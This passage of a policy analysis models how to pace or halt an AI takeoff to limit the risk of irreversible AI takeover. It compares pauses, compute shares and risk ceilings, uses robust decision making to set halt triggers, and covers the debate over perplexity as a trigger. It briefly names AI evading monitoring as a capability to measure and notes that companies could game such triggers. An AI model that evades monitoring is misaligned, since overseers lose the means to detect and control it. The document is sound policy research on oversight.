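These rates come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. In it, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which a risk ceiling could reduce to about 40%. Gan treats the reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. This is the fitted productivity, and a is the true productivity as a multiple of it. If a is 0.5, researchers gain half as much knowledge each month as the fitted productivity implies.

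### The minimum learning time

Suppose the government promises that the total hazard from three leading companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. It wants to keep both promises at every value of *a* that it can't rule out.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach at least ln 57, or about 4.05, by the end of the takeoff. Even with all its compute on safety research, the lab can add no more than 0.236 × a per month, so this takes at least

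4.05 / (0.236 × a) = 17.2 / a months.

The takeoff would last 18 months at full speed, and the second promise allows 12 more, for a total of 30 months. The government can keep both promises only if 17.2 / a is no more than 30, so a must be at least 0.57. At half the fitted productivity (a = 0.5), the lab would need about 34 months. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research can't change this.

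If the government can't rule out values of a below 0.57, no policy can guarantee both promises. In info-gap terms, the promises can't both be kept if true productivity is more than 43% below the fitted value. If safety research might achieve nothing, no deadline is compatible with a ceiling below 2.82 a month. Worst-case reasoning is useful here only if people can agree on a minimum that safety research will achieve.

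Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes the lab uses all its compute for safety research for the full 30 months, which would leave none for building the models.

### Learning first

Gan then looks for a policy that does keep both promises. Under this policy, called learn-then-replay, the lab stops improving its models for 12 months and uses all its compute for safety research. It then develops its models just as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

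Compute quadruples during the year, so in this second phase the compute the lab originally needed for capabilities research is only 12.5% of the total, down from 50%. The lab can use the other 87.5% for safety research, so it continues to learn almost as fast as in the first year.

Both promises hold under this policy if the productivity, a, is at least 0.69. At that value, the lab adds 1.96 to S in the first year and 2.78 over the next 18 months, or 4.74 in total. The minimum calculation gave 4.05 because it counted only the hazard from operating the final model. The last step to that model is just as hazardous at full speed, so the lab must halve the hazard once more, which requires another ln 2, or 0.69. The match between this figure and the productivity of 0.69 is a coincidence. Nobody has shown whether any policy would work for productivities between 0.57 and 0.69.

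The chance of catastrophe is 8% if productivity, a, is 0.69, and 2% if it is at its fitted value. At full speed, the chance is 75% at the fitted value and would be higher at 0.69, because the lab would learn less along the way.

This leaves customers without service for 30 months, so they lose all of its value over the first two years and 13% over five years. The five-year loss is relatively small because full service resumes later in that period, when AI is much more capable and compute much more plentiful.

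Better evidence about safety research would reduce the loss. If the government could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the lab could resume development after only 7.5 months of learning and keep 38.9% of its compute for customers during the second phase. The loss over five years would be 4.1%. At the fitted productivity, the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 2% under the longer plan, because the shorter plan has no safety margin.

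Learning first works well only if early knowledge still protects against later models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the takeoff, the productivity required for learn-then-replay would be 2.2 times the figure in the minimum calculation and would exceed the fitted value.

### When a pause helps most

Gan also calculates the value of a short pause at different times. If A is the total hazard still to come, m is the safety knowledge that a month of research adds, and w is the hazard from operating the current model for a month, each month of pause reduces the total hazard by about

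m × A − w.

At the start of the takeoff, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. The total hazard is then 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% chance of catastrophe. With the usual amount of safety research, a month's pause lowers it by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, less danger remains for the research to reduce and the current model is more dangerous to operate, so from about month 16 of the 18, pausing does more harm than good.

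The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It would rather slow down late in the takeoff, when it thinks going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AI models could help with safety research. For the same reasons, pausing is worthwhile in Bostrom's model only after AGI arrives. Gan tests the idea with a 12-month pause in which the lab shifts its capabilities research to safety. The chance of catastrophe without the pause is 75% in every row.

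| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting to pause makes a noticeable difference only if later safety research is more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points compared with pausing at once. Either pause lowers it by at least 45 points compared with full speed. Whether the lab pauses therefore matters much more than when, provided it doesn't wait until the last few months.

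### Low total risk and a broken ceiling

In the first row of the table, the pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, but it breaks the monthly ceiling. At full speed, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month by the end. A year of extra safety research divides this by about nine, to 0.13, which is still more than twice the ceiling of 0.0492. To stay below the ceiling, the pause would have to last 17.2 months. (This happens to equal the minimum learning time, but the calculation is different.)

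The total risk is low because the hazard is high only briefly. Three-quarters of the risk at full speed comes in the last three months. Learn-then-replay stays within the ceiling because it uses more of the lab's compute for safety during and after the first year.

A looser ceiling can make an early pause unacceptable and a later one acceptable. Suppose later safety research is more productive and early knowledge fades, as in the last row, and the ceiling is 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then keeps to the ceiling only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the lab learns too little to protect against the final models, and if it starts later, the lab has already broken the ceiling. The ceiling increases the total risk in this case, because the best start it permits, month 13.5, leaves a risk of about 32%, compared with 27% for a start in month 9.2.

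A ceiling also allows a large total risk to build up. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay is much safer than this because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that cares mainly about the total hazard could limit that instead, though Gan notes that the same problem with the deadline would arise.

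### When safety research achieves little

The other proposals limit how a lab uses its compute or its models, which fixes the milestone dates in advance but leaves the risk uncertain. A ceiling fixes the hazard instead, so the dates become uncertain. At half the fitted productivity, for example, a lab that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling finishes 25 months late instead of 12.

Gan compares the rules in ten versions of the model, which differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to later AI models, and whether the danger continues after the takeoff. Each rule uses the full year of permitted delay.

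| Limit | Change in risk, in percentage points, across the ten versions |
|---|---|
| Pause with extra safety research | −68 to −21 |
| Minimum shares of compute | −71 to −15 |
| Ban on recent models in AI research | −36 to +12 |
| Risk ceiling | −74 to +24 |

The pause and the minimum shares lower the risk in every version, because they move compute into safety research early. The risk ceiling produces both the best result and the worst. It slows development mostly at the end, so if safety research is weak, the lab spends a long time operating dangerous models.

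The least favourable assumption is that safety research achieves nothing. Under that assumption, minimum shares of compute increase the risk by 5.4 points, and the ban on recent models increases it by 16.8 points. The 16.8-point figure doesn't apply to Amodei's waiting period, because Gan's version of the ban lasts 21 months.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the very start reduces the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. Compute continues to grow during the pause, so the lab afterwards spends less time in the dangerous stages. Bostrom counts this kind of rapid catching up among the ways a pause could backfire. They disagree because Gan assumes that the hazard from taking a step doesn't depend on how quickly the lab takes it. If rushed steps are more dangerous, the pause could fail to reduce the risk or even increase it.

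### How much rests on judgement

Gan stresses that the scenario's figures are judgements, not estimates. No one has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and the 75% is one group's opinion. Gan cites a team of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

The 0.57 in Gan's calculations stays the same at a lower probability of catastrophe only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final model's hazard would be only about 12 times the ceiling, and the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.35. Someone who expects less danger can therefore make both promises more easily.

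A slower takeoff changes the figures less. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the minimum productivity is 0.50, and learn-then-replay works at a productivity of 0.59 or higher. But customers would have to wait 48 months, so they would lose 43% of the value of five years of service instead of 13%.

The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, for example because the final AI helps to make its successors safe. It represents a rival only by the 12-month limit on delay, which stands for how far behind the rival is. A real rival might speed up when the leader slows down, or it might slow down too, since the AI Futures Project expects that Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to copy.

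Gan also assumes that the lab follows the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard accurately. These are strong assumptions for the risk ceiling. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with official approval. Westover also worries that such a system would wait until danger was imminent before slowing development, even if it knew where the danger lay.

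Auditors can check how a company uses its chips more easily than they can check a probability of catastrophe. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the figures, and that no more than 15% of the compute go to work on capabilities. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. They don't expect this to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

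## How would robust decision making set triggers for a halt?

Gan compared pacing rules in ten versions of one model because nobody knew which version was right. Robust decision making (RDM) uses the same idea on a larger scale. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find what the futures where it fails have in common, and revise the plan. The revised plan often includes triggers, which are observations chosen in advance to set off a planned response.

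Robert Lempert and colleagues developed RDM at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. It grew out of a dispute there about computer simulations of war. In April 1982, while a British fleet was on its way to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the people who ran the simulations to predict how the war would go. They declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert and colleagues later argued that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model that can't predict a war may still help planners decide which forces to send.

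### How the method works

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) illustrates RDM with the question of whether governments should only tax carbon emissions or also subsidise clean technology.

The analysts first work with the decision makers to set out the options, the goals, the uncertain inputs and a model that connects them. Here the options were a tax, a subsidy, both or neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how fast new technologies get cheaper and how quickly firms learn from each other.

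They then run every option through many futures. The researchers kept only the settings that reproduced economic history from 1950 to 2000, and from those picked 1,611 futures that were as different from each other as possible. Their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

RDM analysts next look for the conditions under which a plan fails, a step they call scenario discovery. An algorithm searches the results for a short description, such as "damage is high and technology spreads slowly", that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The carbon study predates these algorithms, so its researchers looked for the inputs that mattered most and plotted the results against them. The combination did better than the tax alone except when new technologies spread easily or climate change did little damage, and in those cases it did only slightly worse.

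Finally, the analysts compare the trade-offs, revise the plans and test them again. In the carbon study, a search algorithm ran for weeks without finding a future that contradicted the conclusion.

The carbon study measured each option by its regret, as many RDM studies do, but it didn't choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. RDM analysts more often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below an acceptable limit. An extreme future is then only one of the many counted, whereas under minimax regret it can determine which plan is chosen. Analysts may also judge plans against a fixed standard, such as a legal limit on pollution.

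Robust decision making (RDM) usually shows which beliefs favour which plan, rather than identifying a single best option. People who disagree about the probabilities can then look for a plan that does well under all their views. RDM doesn't start from a best estimate, so Sniedovich's objection to methods that search around a doubtful estimate doesn't apply.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a problem much like the timing of a halt. A village wants economic development, which adds phosphorus to its lake. The lake turns cloudy, perhaps permanently, if the phosphorus exceeds some unknown concentration. Lempert and Collins compared optimal, precautionary and robust strategies.

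ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise, rebuilds the model. If Xₜ is the concentration in year t, the next year's is

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.2 Xₜ + bₜ + Lₜ,

plus another 0.25 if the lake is already above its threshold. Here bₜ is natural pollution, which averages 0.1, and Lₜ is the pollution the village allows. With no human pollution, a clear lake settles at 0.125 and a cloudy one at about 0.44. So if the threshold is below 0.44, a cloudy lake stays cloudy even after the village stops polluting.

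The villagers think the threshold is about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. They gain 1 for each unit of pollution they allow and lose 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. As the lake gets closer to the threshold, they can measure it more precisely, but the risk of crossing it also rises.

The plan that is optimal under the best guess allows 0.31 units of pollution at the start and up to 0.027 more each year. A cautious plan starts at about 0.01, adds at most 0.01 a year and keeps a safety margin twice as large.

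| True threshold | Value of the optimal plan | Value of the cautious plan | Regret of the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | −310.8 | −17.4 | 293.4 |

These figures come from the exercise, which doesn't reproduce the original study exactly. If the threshold is 0.3, the optimal plan raises the concentration to about 0.44 in the first year. The villagers then learn of their mistake and cut pollution sharply, but the lake doesn't recover.

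Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of a robust plan. One trades some performance under the best guess for less sensitivity to error. It weights the expected regret under the best-guess distribution by z, the villagers' confidence in it, and the expected regret under the worst distribution by 1 − z. On the exercise's figures, which use a single threshold for each case, the optimal plan is better only if the odds in favour of the best guess exceed 293.4 to 8.0, or about 37 to 1. The villagers would have to be 97% sure of their best guess.

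Another definition measures robustness by the number of thresholds at which a plan's regret is acceptable. If the regret limit is 12, the cautious plan is acceptable at every threshold the exercise tried, while the optimal plan is acceptable only at thresholds of 0.6 and above. The third definition favours plans that keep options open. Lempert and Collins found similar strategies under all three definitions. They concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to an optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

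In the exercise, the cautious plan acts earlier because it restricts pollution from the first year, before anything has gone wrong. This is worth doing because the damage may be irreversible and the best evidence arrives near the threshold. The same reasons apply to a halt if a takeoff can't be stopped once it has gone too far and if its clearest signs appear late.

Later studies of the lake mostly support this. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) gave the villagers several goals instead of one, and found that the plan with the highest expected utility did much worse on all of them when its assumed probabilities were wrong. *The Lake Problem*, an online guide, cites an earlier study in which people who maximise expected utility make the lake collapse periodically. But deeper uncertainty doesn't always justify more caution. In some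 economic models, people who know almost nothing about an irreversible threshold do less to avoid it, because any sacrifice they could bear barely changes their chance of crossing it.

### Abrupt climate change

In 2012 Lempert and two colleagues ran a similar comparison with DICE, the climate-economy model that Rezai and van der Ploeg also used. They added the possibility that warming would shut down the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, which carries heat northwards. They varied four uncertain inputs: how much the climate warms, how fast the economy becomes less carbon-intensive, how much damage a shutdown would do, and whether the circulation is sensitive to warming at all. Eleven values for each of the first three and two for the last gave 2,662 futures, which they treated as equally likely.

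They compared plans that maximise

β × (average welfare) + (1 − β) × (average welfare in the worst 1% of futures),

where β is the planner's confidence in the probabilities. At β = 1 this is expected-value reasoning. They used the worst 1% instead of the single worst future because the worst future kept getting worse as they sampled more.

| Plan | Cut in emissions in 2015 | Cut in emissions in 2100 |
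|---|---|---|
| Full confidence in the probabilities | about 15% | about 40% |
| No confidence | more than 20% | about 80% |

Intermediate plans gave up a little average welfare for a large improvement in the worst futures. Plans near the cautious end gave up a lot of average welfare for small further improvements. So here too the robust plans acted earlier, but they did this by doing more from the start rather than by bringing forward a single date.

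The researchers also let the planner learn in 2075 whether the circulation is sensitive to warming. The planner hardly changed its plans if it had full confidence in the probabilities, because the circulation made little difference to average welfare, or if it had no confidence in them, because the worst futures were those with the most warming, whatever happened to the circulation. Only a planner with partial confidence responded strongly, and for that planner the information was worth about 20% of a year's world output.

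A trigger, like any other evidence, is useful only if it can change the choice.

### Thirty-six futures for a halt

A full RDM study of a halt would include at least five uncertain inputs: takeoff speed, the time needed to recognise a takeoff, the time needed to impose a halt, the rival's lead or lag, and the progress of safety research. It would measure how often a halt comes in time, how much people lose through delay, and how often a halt is unnecessary.

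A made-up example with three of the inputs can be worked out by hand. The danger point, after which a halt no longer works, is 3, 6, 12 or 24 months away. Evidence that confirms a takeoff arrives after 1, 3 or 6 months. A halt takes 1, 6 or 12 months to impose after it is ordered. These values combine into 36 futures, and the analysts add the possibility of a false alarm.

The losses follow the original table. In a takeoff, a timely halt loses 20 if the government orders it now and 10 if it waits for evidence. A halt that comes too late loses 80. Under a third plan, the government starts preparing now but orders the halt only when the evidence confirms a takeoff. Preparation halves the time needed to impose a halt and adds 2 to the loss from waiting in every future.

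| Plan | Futures in which the halt is too late | Of these, futures in which another plan would have been in time | Average loss in a takeoff | Loss in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 9 | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Wait for evidence | 18 | 9 | 45 | 2 |
| Prepare, and wait for evidence | 13 | 4 | 37.3 | 4 |

Waiting is too late in half the futures. In nine of those, every other plan is also too late, so those nine add nothing to the regret of waiting.

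Analysts then use scenario discovery to find what the 18 failures have in common. Fifteen of them occur when the danger point is at most six months away, but so do three successes. If analysts also require that a halt take at least six months to impose, only 12 futures fit, all of them failures, but they miss the other six failures. They have to choose between missing more failures and including some successes.

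Either description might lead an analyst to the third plan, which makes a halt quicker to impose. With preparation, all the remaining failures occur when the danger point is at most six months away, so the next revision should concentrate on very fast takeoffs.

If the 36 takeoffs are equally likely, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the probability of any takeoff is below 21%. Preparing is best between 21% and 88%, and halting now is best above 88%. Without the option to prepare, the best choice would switch from waiting to halting at 64%. A minister who puts the probability of a takeoff at 30% and another who puts it at 80% would disagree if they could only wait or halt, but both would choose to prepare if they could.

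This favours preparation partly because it assumes that preparation takes few resources and works. The analysis would be more complicated if it included the pace of safety research and a rival's lead, which might cause a halt to end before the danger had passed. With three values for each of these factors, there would be 324 futures.

### How early a trigger must fire

Planners who use RDM often look for assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong. A plan to wait for evidence before halting AI acceleration assumes there will be enough time to stop after the evidence arrives. A government can make that more likely, for example by training inspectors. It can also prepare in case the assumption fails, and watch for signs that the assumption is failing, which planners call signposts. A trigger is the level of a signpost at which the response begins.

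The carbon study had triggers for both policies. The tax rose every year but returned to its starting level if the world entered a recession. The subsidy ended when the technology's market share showed that it had succeeded or failed.

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a related method that Dutch researchers developed mainly for water management, helps planners choose the order of such steps. A dike protects a town only up to a certain sea level, so planners work out when each measure would stop being enough in different futures and which measures could follow it. They avoid first steps that rule out good later ones. In a study for four cities in North Carolina, researchers replaced fixed rules for managing water with triggers based on the current risk of failure, and fixed investment plans with pathways.

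A pathway for AI might begin with inspections, continue with a cap on the compute used to improve models, and end in a halt. The cap would be enough only until better algorithms let companies make dangerous progress within it. Planners would also need a trigger for lifting the halt.

Each trigger has to allow for two delays. Let d be the time between the triggering event and someone's recognising it, and a the time between recognising it and the halt's taking effect. If the danger point comes at month T, the triggering event must come no later than

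T − d − a.

In terms of a measure that rises by at most g a month and becomes dangerous at level D, the trigger must be no higher than

D − g × (d + a).

When progress speeds up, g rises, so the trigger has to be lower. If the two delays total six months, then at the old pace the trigger must be set six months of progress below the danger point. At twice that pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, the trigger must be set twelve months of old-pace progress below the danger point.

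The delays also change the timing example, which assumed that a halt takes effect at once. The maximin date for the halt was month 6, so if a halt takes six months to impose, a government using maximin must order it today. With the same delay, a government using minimax regret would give the order at month 5.3 for a halt at month 11.3.

An earlier trigger produces more false alarms. Suppose the government in the 36 futures has prepared and could act on weaker evidence that arrives in half the time. Its halt would then be too late in 10 futures instead of 13, but the loss would rise from 4 to 22 whenever a false alarm set off the trigger. If a takeoff and a false alarm are equally likely, the earlier trigger is worth having as long as it goes off in fewer than about a third of false alarms.

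Recognising a takeoff may take longer as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR on 20 November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already covers some candidate signposts: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the figures. The triggers in the table below are hypothetical.

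| Signpost | Uncertain input | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI does | Speed of takeoff | The share passes a set level in two reports in a row |
| Share of agents' actions that people can oversee | Safety progress | The share falls while agents' workload grows |
| Share of compute used to improve models | Time needed to impose a halt | A company exceeds its cap or refuses an audit |
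| Gap between the leading developer and its nearest rival | Rival's position | The gap becomes shorter than the planned halt |

The last of these triggers might lead a government to negotiate with the rival or shorten a halt rather than impose one. A later government could also ignore any of the triggers, a problem the carbon study didn't address.

### Perplexity as a trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a series of triggers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should compare their progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A lower score is better. Pachocki suggests that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone.

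Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores on a logarithmic scale. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

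Suppose companies agreed not to let scores fall below 0.70 without better safeguards, scores were falling by 0.01 a month, and it took six months to notice that scores were nearing that limit and stop. The trigger would have to be at 0.70 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.76, a level OpenAI has already reached. If scores were falling twice as fast, the trigger would have to be at 0.82.

Perplexity has an advantage as a trigger because developers can often predict a model's score from smaller training runs. A limit could apply to planned models before anyone trains them, which would largely remove the delay in detection. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute alone wouldn't account for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR making this point, though Tenobrus is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for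 pacing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most basic limitation of perplexity is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

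| Model | Perplexity score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger at 0.89 would have gone off for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which was clearly more capable. Three of Anthropic's models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same perplexity but ranged from 130 to 140 on the index.

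Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a company can change its score by adjusting its training setup or the format of the test. A limit on perplexity would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous, and the trigger would then make the danger harder to detect.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking the scores. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Anthropic also uses its own code, so the two companies can compare how fast their scores are falling but not the scores themselves. A common limit would need a common test, which would have to stay secret so that nobody could train on it.

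Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two measures with independent errors each miss 20% of real dangers and give false alarms in 10% of safe cases. A trigger that requires only one of them to go off would miss 4% of dangers and give false alarms in 19% of safe cases. A trigger that requires both would miss 36% and give false alarms in 1%. Since the loss table has a much larger loss for a missed takeoff than for a false alarm, one measure should probably be enough to trigger at least a review. But if a company can game both measures in the same way, their errors are not independent, and adding the second measure helps much less.

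Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, make a similar choice for limits on compute. Their definition has to hold up even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, partly because companies could then not use their remaining compute for safety.

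Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of capability has equal steps, the way the Celsius scale does. A trigger does not need equal steps to detect whether a model is above or below a line. But deciding how early it must fire requires extrapolation, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. Two analysts who extrapolate the same data on different scales could therefore expect a model to reach the danger point in different months.

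### Can anyone trust the simulated futures?

No RDM study of when to halt AI development seems to have been published yet. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for using these methods in a period when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised, but it is about the rapid growth of human activity since the mid-twentieth century, not AI in particular. Gan's comparison of pacing rules is closer to such a study. The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic contain signposts and limits, but neither company has published tests of them across a large set of simulated futures.

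Such a study would share a weakness of robust satisficing, because its results would depend on which futures the analysts listed. In the made-up example, suppose a regret of up to 15 is acceptable. Halting now passes in all 36 takeoffs and fails in every false alarm. Preparing passes in 32 takeoffs and in every false alarm. Halting now therefore passes in more futures if the analysts include fewer than four versions of the false alarm, and preparing does if they include more. RDM analysts can reduce this problem by showing the results for a range of probabilities, as in the comparison of the two ministers, but they still have to decide how likely each of the 36 takeoffs is relative to the others.

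The lack of a tested model of takeoff is harder to overcome. The carbon researchers could throw out any future that failed to reproduce 50 years of economic history. There is no past takeoff to check a model against, so even absurd futures may stay in the set. Running more futures also won't reveal a mistake if they all share it. For instance, all 36 takeoffs above assume that a halt works if it comes in time.

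Defenders of RDM can reply that an optimal plan relies on the model even more. Suppose the best estimates are that the danger point is 12 months away and that a halt takes six months to impose. If the value of a halt rises with every month of waiting, a planner who trusts these estimates will give the order at month 6. The plan then fails if the danger point comes a month sooner or the halt takes a month longer than estimated. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that a method follows the details of a model or data set so closely that it does badly elsewhere. A simple rule with a wide margin depends on fewer details that could be wrong. The cautious plan for the lake was such a rule, and it gave up 8 when the villagers' best guess was nearly right and saved 293 when that guess was badly wrong.

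Simplicity alone is no protection, since "continue regardless" is the simplest plan in the loss table. A robust plan may also overfit if analysts keep revising it until it passes in every simulated future. They should reserve some futures for a final test, or ask people who oppose the plan to propose new futures.
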